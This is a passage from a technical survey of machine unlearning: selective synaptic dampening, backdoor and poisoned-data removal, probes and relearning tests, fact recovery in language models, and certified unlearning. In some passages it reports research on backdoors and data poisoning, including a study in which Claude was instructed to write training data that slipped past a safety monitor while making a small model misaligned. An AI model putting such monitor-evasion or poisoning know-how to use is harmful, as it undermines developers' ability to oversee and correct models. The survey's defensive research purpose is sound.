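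Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two kinds of influence spread over the weights. In their plots of the ratios that SSD uses to select weights, a few weights reached about 800 for the patch, while the largest ratio for the swapped labels was below 200. A network can detect a white patch with a few specialised weights, but telling cats from dogs depends on many weights that correctly labelled cats and dogs also need. If such a weight matters equally for all 10,000 cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and for nothing else, its ratio is only 5. Lowering α below 5 would select it, but shrinking it would make the network worse at recognising both animals.

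The histogram alone is not conclusive, because the ratios also depend on how many samples share a weight, and CIFAR-10 had ten times as many mislabelled images as patched ones. But SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where each kind of corruption affected 1 per cent of the data, so the difference in sample counts can't be the whole explanation.

### Removing the influence of samples that nobody named

SSD's success with the patch conflicts with the usual definition of unlearning, which requires the unlearned model to match one retrained on the retain set. If the developer finds 50 of the 500 poisoned images, the retain set contains the other 450, and a model retrained on it still has the fault. SSD removes the fault, so on patched images it moves the model away from the retrained one.

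This is an advantage for an engineer. Goel and colleagues argue that retraining is no longer the right standard when some of the bad data is unidentified, because the task then includes inferring what the unidentified samples have in common. But the same behaviour is a defect when the goal is privacy. Suppose 500 patients were scanned on an unusual machine that leaves a mark on every image, and 50 of them withdraw. SSD may shrink the weights that respond to the mark, and so remove what the model learned from the other 450.

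The patch experiments are therefore weak evidence that SSD can erase an individual's data. They show that it can suppress a feature that many samples share. The Gaussian poison is a better test because each sample has its own noise, and SSD failed it.

### A more careful version of SSD

Two of SSD's weaknesses in these tests were that it reduced the model's accuracy and needed well-chosen settings. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, who also developed SSD, tried to correct both in *Potion* (2024).

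They suspect that most of the damage comes from errors in very small importance values. Suppose a weight's importance is 0.00002 for the forget set and 0.00001 for all the data. The ratio is 2, and SSD should leave the weight unchanged. If an error reduces the second value to 0.000001, the ratio becomes 20 and SSD shrinks a weight that the network may need.

Their remedy starts from loss-free SSD, which measures how strongly each weight affects the squared length of the model's output, ‖f‖². The new version uses the length itself:

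Ωᵢ(S) = (1/|S|) Σ |∂‖f(x; θ)‖ / ∂θᵢ|, summed over the inputs x in S

The slope of ‖f‖² equals 2‖f‖ times the slope of ‖f‖, so the squared version gives ten times as much weight to an input whose output is ten times as long. This produces more extreme importance values. Removing the square makes the ratios less sensitive to such inputs.

The other change is an automatic search for α. The program selects few weights at first, then gradually more, and checks after each round what share of the identified images still receive their false label. It stops when this share falls below 20 per cent of its original value. The limit is above zero because, with ten classes, about a tenth of the poisoned images already belong to the class that the attacker chose. Their "false" label is correct, so the network would stop assigning it only if it were damaged.

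Goel and colleagues chose SSD's settings partly by how many of the identified images changed label. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the largest accuracy losses, because it also rewarded changing these correct labels. If so, the 8.9-point loss on CIFAR-10 came from this method of choosing settings as well as from SSD.

The repeat of the patch test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, of which the developer had found between 10 and 100 per cent. The table gives averages over all these cases. Its middle column shows accuracy on patched images as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained without any poison.

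| Method | Recovery on patched images | Change in accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Retraining without the found images | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| SSD, settings chosen as in Goel and colleagues | 83.4 | −5.7 |
| SSD with the new search | 87.5 | −3.8 |
| New importance measure with the new search | 93.7 | −1.4 |

The new search needs no retrained model, which removes one of the main practical obstacles to using SSD. The full procedure took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. The search works because poisoned samples have a visible effect that a developer can check. A developer removing 100 ordinary photographs has no false label to track, so there is no equivalent signal for when to stop.

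Schoepf and colleagues also tested the extreme case in which the developer finds only one poisoned image. The new method still achieved 68 per cent recovery on average, though results varied widely. SSD had no effect.

The methods' success depends on the form of the poison. On a vision transformer, Schoepf and colleagues replaced the patch with a faint wave pattern across the whole image. SSD recovered 28.8 per cent, hardly more than the 26.2 per cent from retraining without the poisoned images that had been found. The new method recovered 80.8 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent for the patch. They suggest that a pattern spread across the whole image is harder to separate from what the network needs for ordinary images. When the patch moved between corners, SSD recovered 74.7 per cent, but the model's accuracy on other images fell by 12.4 points.

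They left out swapped labels because, they argued, such samples have no common feature to remove. In their view, a network has to memorise each mislabelled image separately, so unlearning some can't correct the rest. Goel and colleagues instead argue that the confusion spreads through shared weights. On either account, SSD should fail when the forget set is missing some of the mislabelled images.

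### When the developer knows every bad sample

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods, including SSD, SCRUB and the one-step removal method of Thudi and colleagues. In its poisoning tests on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the developer knew every corrupted sample.

With 5,000 patched images, most methods, including SSD, removed the fault and kept accuracy on clean images high. SSD's success is surprising because the patched images made up 10 per cent of the data, and at that proportion its published formula selects no weights when α = 10. Li and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper, so SSD's success may depend on the batch-averaging error in its original code, which makes it select more weights.

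They also swapped labels between pairs of classes, corrupting 2,500 or 5,000 images. SSD stopped the network from reproducing the false labels, but accuracy on test images fell. SCRUB and the method from Thudi and colleagues did better on both counts. Several other methods restored test accuracy, but the network still gave the corrupted images their false labels, a failure that measuring test accuracy alone would have missed.

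SSD did far more damage when the images in the forget set had nothing in common. When Li and colleagues used it to remove 1,000 random, uncorrupted images from all classes, test accuracy fell from 93 to 50 per cent, while the retrained network stayed at 93. They attribute the drop to SSD's sensitivity to its settings. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points when Foster and colleagues removed 100 random images.

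Pawelczyk and colleagues report less favourable results for SSD than earlier work did. They attribute the difference to the kind of attack, since their poisons were harder to remove than a visible patch.

### Why the list of bad samples may be incomplete

Every method in this section starts from a list of samples, and methods that aim to match retraining can be only as good as that list. A developer could use the samples already found to search for others, but Goel and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when the known samples are few and the corruption is hard to see. *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) starts instead from a language model's harmful outputs and tests whether gradients can trace them back to the fine-tuning examples behind them.

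Screening data before training can also miss samples. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts against the monitor, which resembled those Anthropic uses in production as one of several defences. If a developer later discovers that a model is misaligned, screening may have already cleared the samples responsible.

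Training on a suspicious batch of data alone can also miss poisoning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with almost no effect by itself can produce a backdoor when the training set also contains clean data of a similar kind. When they added correctly labelled digits to the training set of a small handwritten-digit classifier, the share of marked test images it misclassified rose from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. They saw the same pattern in language models.

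Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with clean samples leads the model to associate the unwanted behaviour with the trigger instead of with the task in general. The harm therefore depends on the combination of poisoned and clean data. A developer who trains a test model on the poisoned batch alone could see normal behaviour, conclude that the batch is harmless, and leave it out of the forget set.

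## What can remain in the weights after outputs change

A network can stop naming a class while its inner layers still distinguish that class from the others. Each layer of an image classifier turns the picture into a new list of numbers, its activations, and the final layer computes a score for every label from the last of these lists. For the label "cat", the score is

w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a single number, the bias. If a developer sets b to −1,000, the network never answers "cat" again, but its activations stay the same. A new final layer trained on those activations could recognise cats as well as before.

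*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's outputs can rule out that information about the removed samples remains in its weights. The proof adds the original model's activations to a hidden layer of any model, even a retrained one, and connects them to the output with weights of zero. The resulting network still computes everything the original did, but its outputs don't change for any input, so accuracy, membership inference and comparison with a retrained model's outputs all give the same results as before. This construction is artificial, so the proof doesn't establish how much real unlearning methods leave behind.

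Results on real networks suggest that the problem occurs in practice. In one CIFAR-10 test in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), the descent-ascent method NegGrad+ reduced accuracy on the removed classes to zero whether it changed the whole network or only the final layer. Accuracy on the other classes was about 93 per cent in both cases. When only the final layer changes, the earlier layers retain all the information they had before.

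### Classifiers trained on internal activations

Researchers measure what remains by training a linear probe, a small classifier, on the activations of one layer. They run images from the removed class and the other classes through the network, record the activations, and look for a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. They then test the probe on images that were not used to train it.

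Unlearning should not aim to reduce a probe's accuracy to chance, because a network retrained without dogs still learns about fur and legs from cats and horses, and these features help to identify dogs. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) reports that new probes could recognise a dog from the features of a retrained network. In a test with shapes, the training examples whose features most resembled those of a piano were all pianos, even in a network retrained without pianos.

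Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore train several models without the forget set, using different random seeds, and run the same probe on each. An unlearned model should score within the range of these retrained models at every layer. A higher score suggests the method has hidden the data, and a lower score suggests it has removed more than retraining would.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) instead compares the layout of the activations, using centred kernel alignment. For each network, this measure tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of images. It then compares the tables from two networks and gives 1 if they match apart from scale. The results below are for removing one class, with similarity averaged over ten retrained models.

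| Model | Accuracy on removed class (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) | Similarity to retrained models, removed class | Similarity to retrained models, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.4 | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Another retrained model | 0 | 98.7 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 99.0 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD | 0 | 97.4 | 0.603 | 0.897 |

SSD had removed the class as judged by accuracy, but on the similarity measure it had covered only about a tenth of the distance between the original model and a retrained one. SCRUB, the teacher-and-student method, had moved further away from the retrained model. Yong and colleagues also measured how the average activations shifted. On the removed class, SSD shifted them in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine of 0.88. On the other classes the cosine was −0.34, so SSD had shifted those activations partly the opposite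 way.

Low similarity to a retrained network can come from damage rather than leftover information. Another method in the comparison scored 0.017 on the removed class, but its accuracy on the other classes had fallen to 28 per cent.

### Gradient ascent and SSD in the DAMP comparison

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, looked for leftover information after gradient ascent, SSD and five other methods. They also tested their own method, DAMP, which edits the weights at several depths. At each depth, DAMP calculates the average activations of every class and finds the part of the removed class's average that no combination of the other averages can produce. If q is that direction, with length 1, and W is the next layer's table of weights, the edit is

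W′ = W(I − a qqᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. With a = 1, the next layer no longer responds to q at all. DAMP uses smaller values of a in early layers, which detect edges and colours that all classes share.

The experiments covered four image collections and three networks, and removed whole classes rather than single samples. The paper uses "gradient ascent" for a form of descent-ascent that subtracts a tenth of the loss on the forget set from the loss on the retain set. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the remaining classes after one class was removed. Every model except the original had zero accuracy on the removed class.

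| Model | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 59.7 | 73.9 |
| Retrained | 86.0 | 59.1 | 76.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 59.1 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| SSD | 65.1 | 31.9 | 75.4 |
| Masked output | 86.8 | 59.8 | 77.8 |
| DAMP | 86.2 | 59.3 | 76.5 |

Masking the removed label's output changes no weights, but in Muizz and colleagues' tests it looked like a complete success by these figures.

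For the inner layers, Hatami and colleagues calculated a score they call selectivity:

selectivity = (fall in the probe's ability to detect the removed class) − (fall in accuracy on the other classes)

Selectivity is the drop in the probe's score minus the drop in accuracy on the other classes, with the edited network compared to the original at the same layer. If the probe's score fell by 15 points and accuracy on the other classes by 2, selectivity would be 13 points. In a test that removed cats and dogs from a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the existing methods, including gradient ascent and SSD, had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity. DAMP came closer to the retrained network.

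They also removed the frog class from this network and compared the distances between classes in its deepest layer with those in a retrained network. The existing methods produced distances further from the retrained network's than DAMP did, either because frogs were still distinct or because the other classes had moved relative to one another.

These deep-layer results are plots for one small network, so they are better for ranking the methods than for estimating how much information remains. Selectivity near zero can mean that a method changed little or that it damaged everything equally. DAMP also has an advantage on this test because it removes the kind of linear signal that a linear probe detects.

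The SSD results also need caution because Hatami and colleagues list a threshold of α = 25, which is above the ceiling of 10 for one CIFAR-10 class. They adjusted settings for some networks and data sets, and SSD must have used a lower threshold or a different calculation in this experiment. SSD was also unreliable when they removed nine classes one after another. It eliminated the first class completely but left 94 per cent accuracy on the sixth and 98 per cent on the seventh.

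### How quickly forgotten material comes back

Another way to look for leftover information is to train the unlearned model again on some of the forgotten material and measure how fast it improves. If the weights still contain information about the material, the model should relearn it faster than a model retrained without it would learn it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited a single late layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to remove a backdoor, knowing only 10 per cent of the poisoned images. The trigger then worked on between 1.5 and 7.8 per cent of images, compared with 76 to 100 per cent after retraining on the remaining, still contaminated data. But probes showed that earlier layers still detected the trigger, and the backdoor returned within one to ten training steps. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored it, while the trigger's success rate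 in a network that had never been poisoned stayed near zero after the same step.

SSD succeeded against the white patch in Goel and colleagues' experiments, but they measured the network's predictions, which can't show whether the earlier layers still detected the patch. SSD can change weights in any layer, so it may reach deeper than an edit to one layer would.

Tran and Woo turn relearning speed into a score, the relearning convergence delay. They train the unlearned model on the forget set and add up its remaining error over K steps:

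delay = Σₜ (error after t steps − error of a model fully trained on the forget set), for t = 0 to K

If the second error is zero, a model with errors of 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 has a delay of 1.5, and one with errors of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 has a delay of 2.5.

Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better. If retraining is the standard, the delay should match the retrained model's, so a model that relearns more slowly also fails to meet it. The sum also includes the error before relearning starts, so if the error is the loss, gradient ascent can lengthen the delay just by pushing the loss very high.

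On TinyImageNet, models treated with their method, which combines ascent with random noise in the weights, relearned the forget set slowly and stayed close to the retrained model's accuracy. Models treated with SCRUB relearned it quickly. Those treated with the random-label method SalUn also relearned it slowly, but when the forget set was a random 30 per cent of the data, their accuracy on the retain set was only 57 per cent, against 93 per cent for retraining.

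The measure gave a different result for an image generator. When Tran and Woo added ascent and noise to two existing methods for removing nudity, the generator produced fewer nude images but relearned the material faster. The relearning delay fell from 538 to 517 with one method and from 530 to 507 with the other. They suggest that the optimiser caused this, because the theory behind the measure assumes plain gradient descent.

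In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) review 187 works on preventing or undoing memorisation. They also measured how much of a removed class's accuracy came back when they limited how far the weights could move, instead of limiting time. After gradient ascent on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy returned almost to its level before unlearning. When they unlearned the class by continued training on the retain set, accuracy stayed close to the retrained network's under the same limit. They did not test SSD.

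Many of their experiments used classes whose images had noise added to make them hard to learn from, but the pattern was similar for ordinary classes. Zhang, Xia and colleagues suggest that later training on the class easily reverses an ascent update, whereas longer training on other data overwrites what the network had learned. But continued training doesn't always remove the class. In the CIFAR-10 test in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, accuracy on the classes it was meant to remove was still 48 per cent.

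### Facts in language models

Language models can also retain knowledge that no longer appears in their outputs. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They found that its internal activations represented the books about as well as the original model's did.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts from a strict definition of removal, under which a fact is fully removed when the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training texts had contained that date, a model from which the fact had been fully removed would have ended with the same weights, apart from chance variation.

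Their test works as follows:

1. They collect facts that nobody could work out from one another and unlearn all of them.
2. They train the unlearned model on four fifths of these facts, as multiple-choice questions.
3. They test it on the remaining fifth.

Training on the first group should make the model answer such questions again, without teaching it the answers to the second group. If it then answers the second group correctly, the weights must still have held those facts. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the second group divided by the original model's accuracy on that group after the same training.

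Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They compared descent-ascent, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disturbs the activations that the unwanted text produces. Some of the facts they tested, such as the years of twentieth-century events, came from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. For these facts, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method that kept most of the model's other abilities. Even plain ascent, which does nothing to protect other abilities, often left the facts recoverable.

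Deeb and Roger got a different result for invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Their first experiment suggested that these were recoverable too, but its data listed some names more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer's comment, they corrected the error and repeated the experiment. The recovery rate was then below 35 per cent for descent-ascent and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. Guessing among four answers gives at least 25 per cent, so the first two methods had left little that this test could find.

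A separate experiment showed that the test can detect hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, then ran descent-ascent on the second half alone, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, but training on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent.

The corrected result suggests that recently added samples are easier to remove than ones the model learned long ago. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This fits Thudi and colleagues' estimate for brief fine-tuning runs. A company that fine-tuned a downloaded model on customer letters last month may therefore have a better chance of removing them than one whose pretraining data included them. For the same reason, good results on TOFU, which uses fine-tuning to teach models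 about invented authors, may not carry over to pretraining data.

The evidence comes from one data set, and the birthdays differ from the other facts in more than when the model learned them. They are random, and nothing else in the training data refers to them, while a famous event may appear in thousands of documents. The years of historical events are also hard to derive from one another, but they were recoverable, so independence alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Scattering invented birthdays through the pretraining text would help separate the effects of timing and content.

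The test can also miss information. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back the others. Probes can miss information too, because they read activations, not weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models treated with RMU, even though suitable prompts can still extract the knowledge.

### When the test teaches the model

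Some evidence of hidden knowledge may come from the test itself. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Phi-1.5 on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions it had not trained on. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover and must have picked up patterns that the questions share. The same rise in an unlearned model would look like failed unlearning.

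Searching for a prompt that brings the answers back can have the same flaw. Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers in one such test amount to about 1,430 bits of information, while the prompt could carry about 1,500. The prompt therefore had room for the answers, but the search used fewer than ten of the roughly 1,300 questions, so it could not simply have copied the rest into the prompt.

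Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. After further training, Feng and colleagues' unlearned models regained their original accuracy on a biology test when scored by the letter of the chosen answer. They recovered much less when scored by the probability of the answer's text, particularly if they had been unlearned with NPO, the restrained form of gradient ascent.

A retrained control, which is a model that never saw the forget set, shows whether a test has recovered old knowledge or taught new knowledge. The researcher gives it the same training and questions as the unlearned model. If the unlearned model rises from 25 to 60 per cent and the control from 25 to 55, the test itself accounts for 30 points of the rise, and only the other 5 could come from information left in the weights. Deeb and Roger ran this check for the birthdays. A model that had never learned them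 reached at most 31.2 per cent, so the test taught it very little.

Such a control is practical for image classifiers, and the clean network in the backdoor experiment is an example. For large language models, Shankar and colleagues describe retraining without the forget set as computationally infeasible. Researchers can instead invent facts, fine-tune one copy of a model on them and keep another copy as the control. But this tests unlearning on fine-tuned facts, which seem easier to remove than pretraining facts. The 88 per cent figure for pretraining facts has no retrained control and depends on the assumption that the facts in the two groups are independent.

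### Individual samples

Most of these tests need a forget set whose members have something in common. A probe can't learn to recognise a "removed" group from one photograph, or from a random selection of ordinary photographs with no shared feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a related result about edits that, like DAMP, remove directions from the activations. When the forget set is a random sample of the retained data, the chosen directions are noise, and removing at least as many directions as there are samples in the set makes those samples stand out.

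Relearning speed could work as a test for a single sample that the original model had memorised, such as a photograph of a cat mislabelled "truck". A researcher could train the unlearned model and several retrained models on that photograph and count the steps each needs to output "truck". For an ordinary photograph of a cat labelled "cat", the retrained models would usually classify it correctly from the start, so there would be nothing to relearn.

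## What a guarantee of erasure requires and who could check it

Tests can't prove that a sample's influence has left a model, so a guarantee of erasure has to come from a proof about the procedure that produced the model.

### The definition of certified unlearning

Certified unlearning compares two procedures that both involve chance. One trains a model on all the data and then unlearns the forget set. The other, the reference procedure, never sees the forget set. Let A be the training procedure, U the unlearning procedure, Ā the reference procedure, D the full training data and D_f the forget set. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call U an (ε, δ)-unlearning procedure if some Ā exists such that, for every D, every D_f and every set S of possible models,

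P(U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(Ā(D ∖ D_f) ∈ S) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Here D ∖ D_f is the retain set. The factor e^ε limits how much likelier any group of models can be under one procedure than under the other, and δ allows for rare exceptions. If both are zero, the two procedures produce the same distribution of models.

The set S can contain all the models that fail some test, such as a probe or a relearning run, so the inequality limits every test at once. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two procedures makes a model, and an attacker guesses which one was used. If δ is negligible, the attacker is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 62 per cent for ε = 0.5, 73 per cent for ε = 1 and 99.3 per cent for ε = 5. A certificate therefore provides the upper bound that a membership attack can't. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues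 also prove that certification limits how much forgotten material a model can recover when someone moves its weights a limited distance.

The definition applies to procedures and assigns no ε to a single set of weights. Suppose the reference procedure produces model M₁ 60 per cent of the time and model M₂ 40 per cent of the time, while one operator's unlearning procedure produces M₁ 70 per cent of the time and M₂ 30 per cent of the time. The largest ratio between the probabilities is 0.4/0.3, so this procedure satisfies the definition with ε = ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29 and δ = 0. Another operator's procedure always produces M₁. Because it never produces M₂, its δ has to be at least 0.4. Someone who receives M₁ can't tell from its weights which operator has the better guarantee.

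A certificate also doesn't guarantee a useful model. A procedure that sets every weight to zero satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, because the result doesn't depend on the forget set. The guarantee depends on which reference model is used. Koloskova and colleagues mostly produce theirs by retraining and then applying the same unlearning procedure with an empty forget set. If that procedure adds noise, the certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has received the same noise.

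### Hiding a known distance with noise

A common way to prove such a guarantee has two parts. The first is an upper bound Δ on the straight-line distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones. The second is random noise that hides a difference of that size. For ε below 1, it is enough to add independent, normally distributed noise to every weight with standard deviation

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

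Suppose someone had proved that a method always ends within 0.1 of the retrained weights. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise needs a standard deviation σ of 0.1 × 4.84 / 0.5, or about 0.97. In the direction that separates the two models, the noise is nearly ten times as large as the gap, so it hides the gap well. But nobody knows that direction in advance, so every weight needs the same noise. In a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, the noise has a total length of about 0.97 × √11,000,000, or 3,200, which is about 32,000 times the gap it is meant to hide.

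Real distances can be much larger than 0.1. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) estimated how far removing 10 per cent of the training data moves the weights by comparing ten pairs of training runs with the same starting weights and data order. For CIFAR-10, they settled on a distance of 0.25 for a small vision transformer that started from public pre-trained weights, and 50 for a ResNet-18. At a distance of 50, the formula gives noise of about 480 per weight.

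These are distances between the original and the retrained model. Gradient ascent or selective synaptic dampening (SSD) might shorten or lengthen them, and neither method has a proved bound on the resulting distance for deep networks. The theorem on two-layer ReLU networks described earlier doesn't bound the distance to the retrained model either.

Both methods usually lack the noise as well. SSD makes no random choices, and neither does ascent if each step uses the whole forget set, so any randomness has to come from the original training run. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a stricter version of the definition, in which the attacker knows the starting weights and the order of the training data. Ordinary training followed by SSD then has only one possible result, apart from rounding errors. It could satisfy this version with a small δ only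 if the contents of the forget set did not affect that result.

### Why a low loss on the retain set is not enough

Unlearning can be defined without distances by requiring a model to minimise the loss on the retain set, as retraining does. This definition works if only one set of weights minimises that loss. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) that it fails for networks large enough to fit all their training data. The original model then already has the lowest possible loss on the retain set, so it would count as unlearned without any change.

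In a model with two weights, for example, the prediction is u·x₁ + v·x₂ and the loss is the squared error. The retained sample has the input (1, 0) and the label 3, while the withdrawn sample has the input (0, 1) and the label 4. Training fits both samples with u = 3 and v = 4. The loss on the retained sample is then zero, but v equals the withdrawn sample's label.

The gradient on both samples is also zero at this point, so an ascent step doesn't move the weights. SSD doesn't either, because every weight has zero importance for both the forget set and the full data. Block and colleagues prove this more generally for a single update that combines loss gradients with random noise. If the model fits every sample exactly and the loss is lowest there, the update only adds the noise. But classifiers usually train on the negative log probability, which approaches its minimum without reaching it,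 so ascent on a real classifier does move the weights.

Block and colleagues propose a different target, the simplest of all the models that minimise the loss on the retain set. If "simplest" means having the smallest weights, the target in the example is u = 3 and v = 0, so the withdrawn label is gone. Their method starts from the original model and makes the weights as small as possible, changing them only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the model's predictions on retained samples unchanged. In the example it can change only v, which it reduces to zero.

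They prove that a suitable version of this method reaches the target exactly for linear models and for networks without nonlinear functions between layers. For two-layer networks with nonlinear functions, they prove that the result fits the retain set and needs no more units than the best known bound for a data set of that size. Their evidence for deep networks is experimental. Retraining a deep network won't necessarily find the smallest weights, so even reaching this target exactly might not reproduce the retrained model.

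### Retraining only part of the model

SISA, the sharding method of Bourtoule and colleagues, avoids these difficulties because the operator retrains the model for the affected shard instead of estimating a sample's influence. The result is exact if the operator follows the procedure correctly.

An operator can lower the cost by collecting requests. With S equal shards and k requests that fall at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

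S (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With twenty shards, a batch of five requests affects 4.5 shards on average, and a batch of twenty affects 12.8. Handling twenty requests together takes about 64 per cent as much computation as full retraining, compared with about 100 per cent if the operator handles them one at a time. But when requests are batched, the people who ask first wait longest. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) add in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even the reduced computation may be too much for some operators.

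### Certified removal for linear models

For linear models there is a certified method that closely resembles gradient ascent. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, describe this method, which Guo and colleagues published in 2020. It applies to models such as logistic regression, whose loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minima other than the global one. A ridge penalty makes the minimum unique. The operator adds noise during training instead of at the end, by minimising

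R(θ; D) + b · θ

where R is the total loss with the ridge penalty and b is a list of random numbers with standard deviation σ. When a request arrives, the operator takes the influence-function step described earlier, which is an ascent step on the withdrawn sample multiplied by the inverse Hessian.

The step lands near the new minimum but not exactly on it, so the gradient there is slightly different from zero. The proof relies on the fact that these weights are the exact minimum of another objective, in which b is shifted by the amount of the leftover gradient. If the shift is small compared with the noise in b, an observer can hardly tell the difference. The operator therefore keeps a running upper bound β on the size of the leftover gradient, and increases it after each removal:

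β ← β + γ ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, X is the table of the remaining samples' features, and γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. Once β exceeds σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ)), the operator has to retrain from scratch with fresh noise. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this limit is about a fifth of σ. More noise therefore allows more removals before retraining, but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

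Marchant and colleagues cite results from Guo and colleagues in which one removal was about a thousand times faster than retraining, or the model could handle up to 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Accuracy dropped only slightly. The certificate doesn't limit computation, though, because difficult samples make retraining necessary sooner.

The proof fails for deep networks, whose loss isn't convex. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested a related method that also combines noise with a step based on the inverse Hessian, and is certified for convex losses. They applied it to a small image network trained on CIFAR-100 and found, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true ε was above 142. That was the highest value for any method in their study, including those without a certificate.

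### Rewinding and noisy fine-tuning

Rewind-to-delete, by Mu and Klabjan, covers some nonconvex losses. The operator returns to an earlier state of the model, trains from there on the retain set, and adds noise to the final weights. According to Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, the operator needs either a lot of storage for past states or a lot of computation to reconstruct one.

The proof assumes that training used ordinary gradient descent on the full data set and that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights. Networks with ReLU functions violate the second assumption, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. Koloskova and colleagues note that the required noise grows exponentially with the constant that measures smoothness.

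Noisy fine-tuning makes no assumption about the loss or how the operator trained the original model. To limit the distance between the original and retrained weights, the operator scales down any weight vector whose norm exceeds C₀ until its norm equals C₀. Any two models are then at most 2C₀ apart. Adding enough noise to hide this distance would already give a certificate, but for C₀ = 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise would need a standard deviation of 388 per weight.

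Noisy fine-tuning instead spreads the noise over many training steps on the retain set:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η (clip(g_r) + μθₖ) + noise

where g_r is the gradient on the retain set, "clip" shortens it to length C₁ if it is longer, and μ is the strength of weight decay. To see why this works, imagine the original and the retrained model going through the same steps. Clipping means that the gradients can push the two models apart by at most 2ηC₁ per step. Weight decay shrinks the gap between them, and the noise hides what is left. The method never uses the forget set, so it involves no ascent and has no target loss that it could overshoot.

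Without weight decay, the noise in each step needs a variance of

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T)

for a run of T steps. With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and η = 0.01, the best choice is T = 200, which lowers the noise from 388 per weight in one dose to 58 per weight in each step. The 200 doses add up to more noise than the single one. But training can repair some of the damage between doses, and weight decay also shrinks the noise from earlier steps.

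Koloskova and colleagues tested the method at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 on networks with about 4,000 weights for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, removing a random 10 per cent of the data. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then overtook the accuracy of retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how many passes over the data each approach needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

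| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noisy fine-tuning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| 50% | 30 | 23 | 23% |

They also froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images and trained a small three-layer network on its output. Only the small network was trained on the forget set, so a certificate for that part covered the whole model. Noisy fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10 per cent sooner than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60 per cent in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

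### Limiting every sample's influence during training

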